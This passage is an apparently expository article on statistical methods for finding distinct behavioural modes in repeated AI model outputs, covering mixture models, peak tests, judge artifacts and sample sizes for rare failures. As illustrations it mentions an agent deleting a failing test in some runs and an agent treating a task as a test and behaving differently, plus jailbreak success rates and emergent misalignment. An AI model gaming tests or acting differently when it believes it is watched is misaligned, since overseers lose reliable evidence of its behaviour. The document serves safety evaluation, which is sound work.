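# Statistical methods for detecting distinct modes of behaviour in sampled AI model outputs

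## What a behavioural mode is and what an average hides

A language model given the same prompt a hundred times will usually write a hundred different answers, which differ mostly in wording. Sometimes the answers fall into distinct kinds. A model may refuse a dangerous request in most answers and comply in a few, or an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) may fix a software bug in most attempts and delete the failing test in the rest. A behavioural mode is a distinct kind of behaviour that recurs across runs of the same model in the same setting. A run is one complete sampled output, from a single answer to a long agent transcript. Finding modes means recognising subgroups in unlabelled data, an old statistical problem that Karl Pearson worked on in 1894. Many of the methods that suit AI models come from that tradition.

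An evaluator might use a judge, another language model that grades outputs, to score two models for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Both models average 0.05. Model A scores 0.05 in every run and might add a slightly careless remark to otherwise sound medical advice. Model B scores 0 in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other, where its advice could kill someone.

At 100,000 conversations a day, Model B would give the dangerous advice to about 5,000 people, while Model A would give it to nobody. The models also need different fixes. Model A needs a small correction to all its answers, whereas fixing Model B requires finding out what happens in the one run in twenty that goes wrong. Model B's failure is also easy to miss. An evaluator who runs the prompt once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who runs it ten times still has a 60% chance of missing the failure (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

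In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers measured how often answers were unsafe and had a reasoning model grade the harmfulness of the unsafe ones on a four-level scale from negligible to high. Training for safe answers, rather than simply for refusals, moved the unsafe answers towards the lower levels, which a failure rate alone would not have shown. However, they grouped the results by the user's intent, which pools many prompts. A 5% harm rate over a hundred prompts could come from five prompts that always produce harmful answers. That would not be evidence of a behavioural mode, which is a difference between runs of the same prompt under the same conditions.

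Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much one run per prompt can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, first taking a single answer with no randomness and then drawing 10,000 random answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single try, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% over 10,000 tries. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on the single try, but gave at least one harmful answer to only 63.9% of the requests over 10,000 tries.

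Judge error could explain part of that rise. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 draws, flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. But the judge used for Llama flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms fall evenly across requests, they affect at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers, and most of the 74% is real unless the judge errs far more often on Llama's answers. The counts don't show whether those harmful answers form a mode. They could be a distinct kind of answer, or the far end of a range that shades gradually from firm refusal into partial help.

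### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model does not produce an answer in one piece. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

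Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. A program called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first three rows below are theirs. The last applies top-p sampling, another common setting, to their figures at temperature T = 1.

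| Setting | look up order | escalate case | ask to clarify | deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Decoding settings can make a mode appear or vanish even when the model's scores stay the same. In top-p sampling, the decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest before drawing a token. With p = 0.9, the two leading tokens reach only 0.839, so the decoder keeps the third as well, and denial falls from about 19 runs in 1,000 to none. The kept group is larger where the distribution is flatter, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains, so the same p can remove a rare token at one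 point in a text and keep it at another.

Evaluators cannot always choose these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that set a non-default temperature or top-p return an error. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page states that support for such parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. When evaluators cannot change the settings, they can only study the distribution the provider serves.

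The scoring step returns the same scores when given the same text, model weights and numerical environment. Hydari and Iqbal attribute the randomness within the model call to the decoder's draw, and add that deployed agents also vary for outside reasons, such as a changed web page or a server that batches requests differently.

One draw can matter a great deal, because every later token depends on it. If the support agent above draws "deny request", the customer gets a refusal, and the rest of the run builds on it. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens. An evaluator will never see more than a tiny fraction of them, and will almost never see a long answer twice. It is therefore more useful to ask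 which kinds of run occur, and how often.

### The mixture formula

Statisticians write a population made of several kinds as a mixture:

p(y|x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(y|x)

The symbol x is the prompt and everything else held fixed, such as the available tools and decoding settings. The symbol y is a run, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. The index k numbers the kinds of behaviour. The mode weight πₖ is the share of runs of kind k, so the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The term pₖ(y|x) is the distribution of runs within kind k, which still vary in wording, length and detail.

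Model B has two kinds of run, safe ones with weight π₁ = 0.95 and dangerous ones with weight π₂ = 0.05. Its average score is the weighted sum of the averages for each kind, 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Model A, which has only one kind of run, has the same average, and so does a model that scores 0.5 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. The average alone therefore cannot determine both how common a behaviour is and how bad it is. The full set of scores can often distinguish these cases, but it has to be interpreted carefully because the formula is much easier to satisfy than it looks.

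Any distribution can be written as a mixture. For example, a model's answers can be split by whether they contain an even or an odd number of words. If π₁ is the share of even answers and p₁ is the distribution of runs among them, with π₂ and p₂ defined likewise for the odd ones, the formula holds exactly, but nobody would say that the model has an "even" mode. Grouping runs by their first token also gives a mixture, with one component for each possible first token, weighted by that token's probability. This is true of every model that samples token by token, on every prompt. A good fit to a mixture is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model contains separate mechanisms.

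### Peaks, components and latent states

People who say that an AI model "has two modes" may be making any of three claims. They may mean that the distribution of a score has two peaks, or local maxima. They may mean that the data are described well by a mixture model with two components, which are the distributions that the model adds together. Or they may mean that the system has two latent states, which are unobserved conditions that last for all or part of a run and affect several of its behaviours. Any of these can occur without the others. Peaks are features of a measurement's distribution, components are part of the analyst's description, and latent states are part of the system itself.

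The combined heights of men and women form a single peak, although they are the textbook example of two groups producing two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, used survey figures for Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2.92 inches, and the women averaged 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75 inches. An equal mix of two normal distributions (bell curves) with those values has one broad hump, even though the groups are real and anyone can check who belongs to which.

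A mixture of two equally weighted normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, a rule that goes back to 1904. The proof uses the fact that a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint between them is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upward there and their sum has a dip with a peak on either side. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and the sum has its maximum there. At exactly two standard deviations there is still one peak.

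Suppose a judge's scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 10 within each of two equally common kinds of answer. The combined distribution has one peak if the two kinds average 40 and 60, and two peaks if they average 40 and 65. Even then, the dip between the peaks is only about 13% deep, and a small sample would easily hide it.

Safety evaluators often look for rare behaviour, and the rarer it is, the further apart the two means must be for the curve to show two peaks. Schilling and colleagues calculate that with equal standard deviations and a 30/70 split, the means must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The same condition gives roughly 3.6 for a 5/95 split, the proportions of Model B. A rare kind of behaviour can therefore differ plainly from the common kind on average and still add only a slight shoulder or a longer tail to the curve.

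Peaks can also appear in data that contain no distinct groups. Schilling and colleagues point to a spike at exactly six feet in the self-reported heights of 77 male students at one Californian university. Men an inch or two shorter had most likely rounded up. A judge that tends to give round scores could produce the same kind of spike in a set of harm scores. Chance can also produce peaks, as in a famous 1914 photograph of 175 male college students lined up by height, which shows two clear humps.

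When each run has several measurements, a mixture of normal distributions can have more peaks than components. For instance, two elongated groups whose long arms cross can produce a third peak at the crossing. In *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, Ray and Lindsay (2005) developed the general theory of how many peaks such a mixture has. *A ridgeline correspondence criterion* (2026) proves that the number of peaks is always finite, which earlier upper bounds had to assume. A mixture can also have fewer peaks than components, so the number of components can't be found by counting peaks.

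Latent states are the hardest of the three to establish. In some runs, an agent's early reasoning might treat the task as a test, and the agent might then ask permission more often, leave more files alone and write more formally for the rest of the run. If it does nothing harmful in either kind of run, the harm score is always 0, and the state would show only in the other behaviours, which would tend to change together from run to run. It is also common for a mixture to fit well when there is no latent state. Answer lengths, for example, often have a long right tail, and two normal distributions will usually fit them better than one, even if a single process produced every answer. To show that a component corresponds to a latent state, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the fit, such as the point in the text where runs diverge or a difference in the model's internal activity.

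### The order of work

An evaluator who suspects a distinct mode does best to plan the sampling before collecting any data, deciding which prompts to repeat, what to hold fixed and how many runs to draw. Scoring comes next, because the judge's mistakes affect every later result. The evaluator can then test whether the scores have more than one peak and fit mixture models to estimate the number and size of the components. Runs with several labels or open-ended text need related methods that don't rely on a single score. After that, the evaluator can compare results between model versions, between conditions and over time.

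A group that passes all these checks may still be an artifact, an apparent mode that comes from the scoring, the decoding, the serving system or the analysis. Researchers should rule this out before trying to trace the cause inside the model, because tracing takes far more effort, which would be wasted if a quirk of the judge had produced the apparent mode. The last step is to report the result. For Model B, the report would include the 5% weight with its margin of error, a description of what happens in the dangerous runs, and the settings under which they occurred.

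## Planning the samples: what to repeat, what to hold fixed and how many runs

Failure rates can differ between runs of one prompt, between prompts, between versions of a model, and between models trained separately from the same recipe. Evaluators can detect only the variation they sample, so they have to decide what to repeat and what to hold fixed before sampling.

### Levels of variation

The first level is repeated runs of one prompt, where behavioural modes appear. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs.

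But those 20 runs mix variation between runs at the same temperature with variation between temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27.3% of requests changed label over all 20 runs, 23.6% over the five runs at temperature 1, and 5.1% over the five at temperature 0. A request also has more chances to change label in 20 runs than in five. If an evaluator pools temperatures and finds two groups of answers, the groups may be the low-temperature runs and the high-temperature runs.

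Prompts are a separate source of variation, and how much they contribute depends on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) covers 12 models, each sampled 100 times on each of ten creative prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas in an answer, prompts accounted for 4% of the variance and repeated sampling for 34%.

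Equal averages can hide such differences. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation was between answers to the same question.

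One run per prompt can't separate variation between prompts from variation between runs of the same prompt, but a second run can. If five prompts in 100 always fail, the same five will fail again. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, a prompt fails twice with probability 0.05² = 0.25%, so the evaluator would probably see no double failures.

Varying a prompt's wording shows whether a model fails on the task itself or only on one phrasing. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses families of five prompts, each with an original and four variants that change details such as names or the order of clauses. It includes a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it, so the families are good for finding failures but will overstate how common those failures are.

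Money spent on repeats is not available for new prompts. With J prompts and n runs of each, the squared standard error of the average failure rate is

B/J + W/(Jn)

where B is the variance of the failure rate between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Suppose prompts fail 5% of the time on average and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then B = 0.01 and W = 0.0375. A thousand prompts run once each give a standard error of 0.7 points, while ten prompts run 100 times each give 3.2 points. The wide design is much better for estimating the average over all such prompts, and useless for finding a mode on any one of them.

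A sensible compromise is to screen many prompts with a few runs each, then repeat the suspicious ones hundreds of times. The second stage needs fresh runs. If each of 1,000 prompts fails 2% of the time, about 96 of them will fail at least once in five runs and so appear, by chance, to fail at least 20% of the time.

The model version and the date of each run also matter. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations with repeated queries, warns that a model's drift over time is systematic but looks like noise in a snapshot. If a provider updates a model halfway through an evaluation, the pooled runs may contain two kinds of behaviour that never coexisted. Evaluators who compare two conditions should alternate between them so that any drift affects both equally.

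The last level is training, where a seed fixes random choices such as the order of the data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 small models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe and two seeds for the later safety training. They drew 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get models to answer harmful requests, and compared how often each prompt got past refusal.

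After correction for sampling noise, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. A prompt that exposes a harmful mode in one model may therefore expose nothing in another trained on the same data.

The same problem affects claims about fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the training seed, with a fixed benchmark and no randomness in decoding, and found that training variance was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar allows for. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-source models for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only 2 of them showed it consistently across seeds.

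### Two peaks across training seeds

Scores can have two clear peaks across training seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) took the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. They did this with 80 different seeds. One cluster of models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they had not learned the answer format. The other scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, or higher. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the multiple-choice test, which is a continuous measure, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

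Each point in the distribution is one model's average score over many questions. A model in the low cluster fails almost every time, and one in the high cluster reliably produces a valid answer, so the two clusters can appear even if no model has two modes in its own runs.

The opposite can happen as well. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, with training examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. On the test sentences, the correct rule scores 100% and the other 0%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, whereas three-layer models formed a single peak around 70%. A score of 70% means that a model applies the rules inconsistently, so here one peak across seeds went with mixed behaviour inside individual models. (The mixing was across test sentences, and the experiment did not repeat a sentence to see whether the answer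 changed.)

Retraining experiments estimate how likely the next model is to have a fault. To estimate how often a particular deployed model will show the fault from run to run, the evaluator has to sample that model.

### Why one yes/no outcome per run is not enough

Sampling the right model isn't sufficient either. If each run yields a single yes or no, no number of runs can reveal a mixture.

Suppose a model has two latent states. State A has weight 10% and fails 90% of the time, and state B has weight 90% and fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is

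0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108

A model with one state and a constant 10.8% chance of failing gives exactly the same distribution of results. In a million independent runs, we would expect both models to fail 108,000 times, with the same scatter around that number. More runs would make the estimate of the failure rate more precise, but they wouldn't help distinguish the two models.

The evaluator needs grouped observations, meaning several measurements known to come from the same latent state. Suppose there are two states, one that occurs 10% of the time and has a 90% failure rate, and one that occurs 90% of the time and has a 2% failure rate. Two measurements from the same group then both fail with probability 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.02² = 8.1%. If there is only one state, with the same overall failure rate of 10.8%, the probability is 0.108² = 1.2%.

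| Result of two measurements | Two states | One state |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Exactly one fails | 5.3% | 19.3% |
| Neither fails | 86.5% | 79.6% |

A hundred pairs would produce about eight joint failures in one case and about one in the other. The amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds 1.2% is the variance of the failure rate between states, so it is zero only when the failure rate is the same in every state.

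Pairs of measurements show that the failure rate varies, but they don't determine the states. A model where one state has weight 8.05% and always fails, and the other fails 2.99% of the time, would give the same results for pairs as the two-state column. A third measurement distinguishes the two models, because a state that always fails can't produce exactly two failures out of three. Exactly two of three measurements fail in 2.5% of groups from the original model and 0.2% of groups from the alternative.

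### How many measurements each group needs

In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that any mixture of m components, whatever their shape, is identifiable from groups of 2m − 1 observations. This means that no other mixture with m or fewer components gives the same distribution of groups. They also proved that the group size can't be reduced without further assumptions, since for every m there is some mixture that is not identifiable from groups of 2m − 2.

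For yes/no outcomes, counting unknowns suggests how many measurements each group needs. With m states, there are m failure rates and m − 1 free weights, or 2m − 1 unknowns. A group of n measurements can contain 0 to n failures, and the probabilities of those counts add up to 1, so n of them are independent. Two states therefore need three measurements per group, and three states need five.

More informative measurements reduce the number of observations needed per group. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) showed that (2m − 1)/(k − 1) observations per group suffice if every set of k components is linearly independent, meaning that none of the k distributions is a weighted combination of the others (negative weights included). The value of k can be as high as 2 with yes/no outcomes and 3 with three labels, such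 as refusal, partial help and compliance. The table rounds the formula up to whole observations and uses the largest k that the labels and states allow.

| Number of states | Yes/no outcome | Three labels | At least as many labels as states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Pairs are enough under a stronger condition, which holds, for example, if every state sometimes produces a kind of answer that no other state ever does. Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020) think the 2m − 1 rule is probably pessimistic in practice. Their paper, *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, gives a method for estimating the components from pairs when the stronger condition holds, but the method requires the number of components, which an evaluator usually doesn't know.

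All these results describe what could be learned from an unlimited number of groups. They don't establish how many groups are enough, and distinguishing states with similar failure rates may take a great many.

### Getting grouped observations from a language model

The theorems assume that observations within a group are independent draws from the same component. This is hard to arrange with a language model.

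Asking several questions in one conversation makes the model's earlier answers part of the text from which it computes the later ones, so a model that has just complied with a harmful request may be more likely to comply again. Suppose a model has no latent states and fails the first question 10.8% of the time. If failing the first question raises its chance of failing the second to 75%, it fails both 0.108 × 0.75 = 8.1% of the time, the same rate as with states A and B.

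Evaluators can measure this carry-over by writing the first answer themselves. They insert a refusal in half of the conversations and a compliant answer in the other half, then compare the answers to the second question. If these differ greatly, failures that occur together in ordinary conversations are weak evidence for a state that existed before the first answer. Asking the questions in separate conversations removes the carry-over, but the answers may then come from different states.

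Another option is to code several behaviours in one run, such as whether an agent asked permission, deleted files or mentioned being tested. This needs no extra sampling, but the behaviours are different measurements with different base rates, and one may directly cause another. Latent class analysis is the method for such data.

The cleanest approach is to stop a run partway, keep the text so far (the prefix) and sample several continuations from it. The model computes each token's probabilities from the preceding text, so anything already settled in the run is in the prefix, which all the continuations share. Given the prefix, the continuations are also independent of one another, provided that the serving system treats each request separately. This approach requires an interface that can resume an answer from supplied text.

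Each prefix may have a slightly different failure rate, so the prefixes may not fall into a small number of states. An excess of joint failures shows that the rate varies between prefixes, but the rates could vary gradually from low to high rather than falling into distinct groups. A prefix that stops too early may end before the model has entered either state, and one that stops too late may already contain the failure.

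How the data are grouped determines what the components represent. Repeated runs grouped by prompt can reveal kinds of prompt, and test results grouped by training seed can reveal kinds of model. Only observations grouped within a run can reveal latent states of that run.

### How many runs a rare mode needs

A mode with weight π appears at least once in n independent runs with probability

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

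For a mode that occurs in 1% of runs, 100 runs give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 runs give a 95% chance. One example is not much to work with, so the last column gives the approximate number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least ten.

| Mode weight | Runs to see it once | Runs to see it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 310 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,700 |
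| 0.01% | 29,956 | 157,000 |

These samples are far larger than those needed to find a model's usual behaviour. Larsen recommends three runs per prompt at low temperature, which was enough for the label to match the majority label in a larger sample more than 97% of the time. But three runs have only a 3% chance of showing a mode that occurs in 1% of runs.

It is also unsafe to stop sampling once the common answers have settled. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked models to assign probabilities to 300 airports as a traveller's destination. The most probable destinations stabilised quickly, but the list of airports given any probability kept growing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it grew from 29 airports after one query to 100 after twenty.

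When observations are grouped, the n in the formula is the number of groups. Three hundred continuations of one prefix sample the state at the end of that prefix only once. An evaluator who takes three measurements per group needs 299 groups, or 897 measurements, to have a 95% chance of including a state that occurs 1% of the time.

Estimating a mode's weight precisely also takes more runs than detecting the mode. If 5 of 100 runs give harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the weight is roughly 1.6% to 11.3%. With 50 of 1,000, it narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

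If the behaviour never appears in n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its weight, π, at about 3/n. The bound is the value of π at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. After 299 clean runs the bound is 1%, which could still mean 1,000 failures a day at 100,000 conversations a day.

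Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result can be weak evidence about rare harms. A perfect score on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it hardly helps to choose between the two. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate.

The rule of three assumes roughly independent trials, and the rate it bounds depends on whether those trials are different prompts or repeated runs of the same prompts. One clean run on each of 520 prompts bounds the average rate over prompts of that kind at about 0.6%, but a prompt that produces the mode in 5% of runs had a 95% chance of not showing it in its single run. Fifty-two clean runs on each of ten prompts bound the average rate for those ten at the same 0.6%. But ten prompts are a small sample,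 so about a quarter of similar prompts could still have a serious fault.

Evaluators should therefore report counts. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule might not mean zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 runs, for example, also round to 0%.

### What to log

Later checks for artifacts depend on details that can't be reconstructed after the runs. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs from both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and all settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives similar advice and adds the judge's prompt and version. A search for modes also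 needs labels for the levels and groups.

| What to record for each run | What it lets the evaluator check |
|---|---|
| Prompt, prompt family and system prompt | Whether a group of answers comes from a few prompts |
| Conversation or prefix, and position within it | Which measurements share a state, and whether earlier answers affect later ones |
| Model version, provider and time of request | Whether the groups match an update or a change of server |
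| Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, token limit and random seed if available | Whether the groups match a decoding setting |
| Full output, tool calls and reason for stopping | Whether the groups are complete and truncated answers |
| Judge version, judge prompt and raw judge output | Whether the groups survive a change of judge |

The log should include runs that crashed, timed out or hit the token limit, because dropping them can change a mode's weight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and 25 of those hit the token limit while no safe run does. If the evaluator discards truncated runs, 25 harmful runs remain among 975, and the harmful mode's weight falls from 5% to 2.6%.

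## Scoring the runs and testing a score for more than one peak

Peak tests work on numbers, so the evaluator first has to score each run. For open-ended answers, the evaluator usually uses a judge, whose scoring tendencies can produce two peaks in the scores even when the model has only one kind of behaviour.

### Peaks that come from the judge

Judges tend to use only a few values of a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, where GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. A 1–10 scale still left 27.1% tied.

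Each judge's scores for the same answer also varied. Each one scored every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

The distribution of scores depends on the judge as well as the answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four judges rate the same mathematical solutions from 1 to 10. Scores from the two GPT-OSS judges covered most of the scale, while most scores from the two Qwen judges were near 10. For the GPT-OSS judges, changing the grading instructions barely affected how the solutions ranked (all rank correlations were above 0.9).

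Stable ranks are reassuring for comparing answers, but they don't help much with peaks, which depend on the gaps between scores. If answers vary evenly from harmless to harmful, a judge can rank them perfectly and still create two peaks by pushing scores below the middle towards 0 and scores above it towards 100.

The numeric range in the judge's instructions can also change its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only this range, keeping the answers, the criteria and the judge (GPT-5-mini) fixed. They tried 13 ranges, from ordinary ones such as 0–5 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. On the other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

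Some of that movement is probably the judge's ordinary inconsistency, but inconsistency can't explain the scores on a range of 6.2 to 7.2. There the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of its ratings, apparently favouring a round number over the maximum of 7.2. A 7.0 on that range converts to 80. On the 0–5 range, the judge gave the top score, which converts to 100, in 78.9% of ratings. An evaluator who pooled scores from the two ranges would see one peak at 80 and another at 100, both from the same answers.

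Kim and colleagues then told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On maths problems, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% for the 6.2–7.2 range. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Scoring harm is more like the open-ended case, so evaluators should probably use a plain range such as 0 to 100, describe in words what several points on it mean, and never change it partway through. How much the scores moved also depended on the judge. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

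### Steadier scores and rescoring

A judge produces its score by drawing a token from a set of probabilities, so a single score discards most of what the judge computed. The expected score keeps more of it:

S = Σ s p(s) / Σ p(s)

Both sums run over the permitted scores s, and p(s) is the judge's probability of giving score s. If the judge gives probability 0.5 to a score of 20, 0.3 to 30 and 0.2 to 40, the expected score is 27. The division is needed because the judge usually gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores.

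*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined expected scores with a finer scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs in which the judge's separate scores contradicted its head-to-head comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%.

Some ways of using the probabilities make the problem worse. Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1, so this method would produce two peaks for almost any set containing both good and bad answers.

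An expected score of 50 might mean that the judge rated the answer as moderately harmful, or that its probabilities were split between 0 and 100, so evaluators should record the spread as well. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, or the judge reasons at length before scoring, evaluators can average several scores instead. Son and colleagues found that the average of eight scores typically differed from the average of 64 by no more than 5% of the scale's length.

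Averaging can also recover a peak that the judge's errors have hidden. In the earlier example, two equally common kinds of answer average 40 and 65, and their scores have two peaks when the standard deviation within each kind is 10. If the judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 8, the standard deviation within each kind grows to √(10² + 8²) = 12.8. The means are then only 1.95 standard deviations apart, and the second peak disappears. Averaging four scores per run halves the standard deviation of the judge's error, which raises the separation to 2.3 standard deviations and restores the second peak.

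When scores fall into two groups, the easiest check is to score the same runs again, preferably with a different judge and a different scoring range. Suppose 90 of 200 runs score high. If those runs differ from the others, nearly all of them should score high again. If all the answers are alike and the judge is choosing between two values at random, only about 45% of the 90 should.

### Cut-offs in emergent misalignment studies

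Many safety studies choose a cut-off and count the runs beyond it instead of looking for peaks, so the cut-off defines the mode. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, uses this method.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o rate answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, using expected scores. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Saxena fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, always with a particular formatting instruction in the prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction and 0% to 1.0% of the time without it.

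Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same alignment limit but required a coherence of at least 70. They reported rates of 26.8% for a model trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for one trained on risky financial advice and 27.3% for one trained on extreme-sports recommendations.

An answer with an alignment of 20 and a coherence of 60 counts as misaligned under Saxena's rule but not under Haseeb and Tahir's. A coherence requirement makes sense because a damaged model may produce gibberish that scores badly for alignment. But a stricter requirement can only lower the count, so it can't explain Haseeb and Tahir's higher rates. The two studies also used different models, prompts and judges, and the published rates don't show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

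A count of answers below a cut-off doesn't establish that those answers form a separate group. If alignment scores follow a single bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, 9.1% of answers fall below 30. If the mean drops to 45, 15.9% do. That increase of about three quarters could look like the growth of a misaligned mode, even though it comes from a small downward shift in all the scores.

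Evaluators can check for this by moving the cut-off. With the bell curve centred on 50, the share of answers below the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 15.9% when the cut-off moves from 25 to 35. If 10% of answers score around 10 and the rest around 85, with almost none in between, the share stays at about 10%.

The rates also pool several prompts. Saxena drew 50 answers to each of eight questions, so two of them could account for nearly all of the 22.8%.

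### Two prompts, 200 runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs two prompts 200 times each, and the judge scores every answer for harm from 0 to 100 but uses only multiples of ten.

| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of Prompt 1 | 12 | 48 | 80 | 48 | 12 |
| Runs of Prompt 2 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 30 |

The histogram of scores has one hump for Prompt 1 and two for Prompt 2. A histogram like this should come before any test. The tests then estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce the second hump.

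The simplest statistic is the bimodality coefficient:

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

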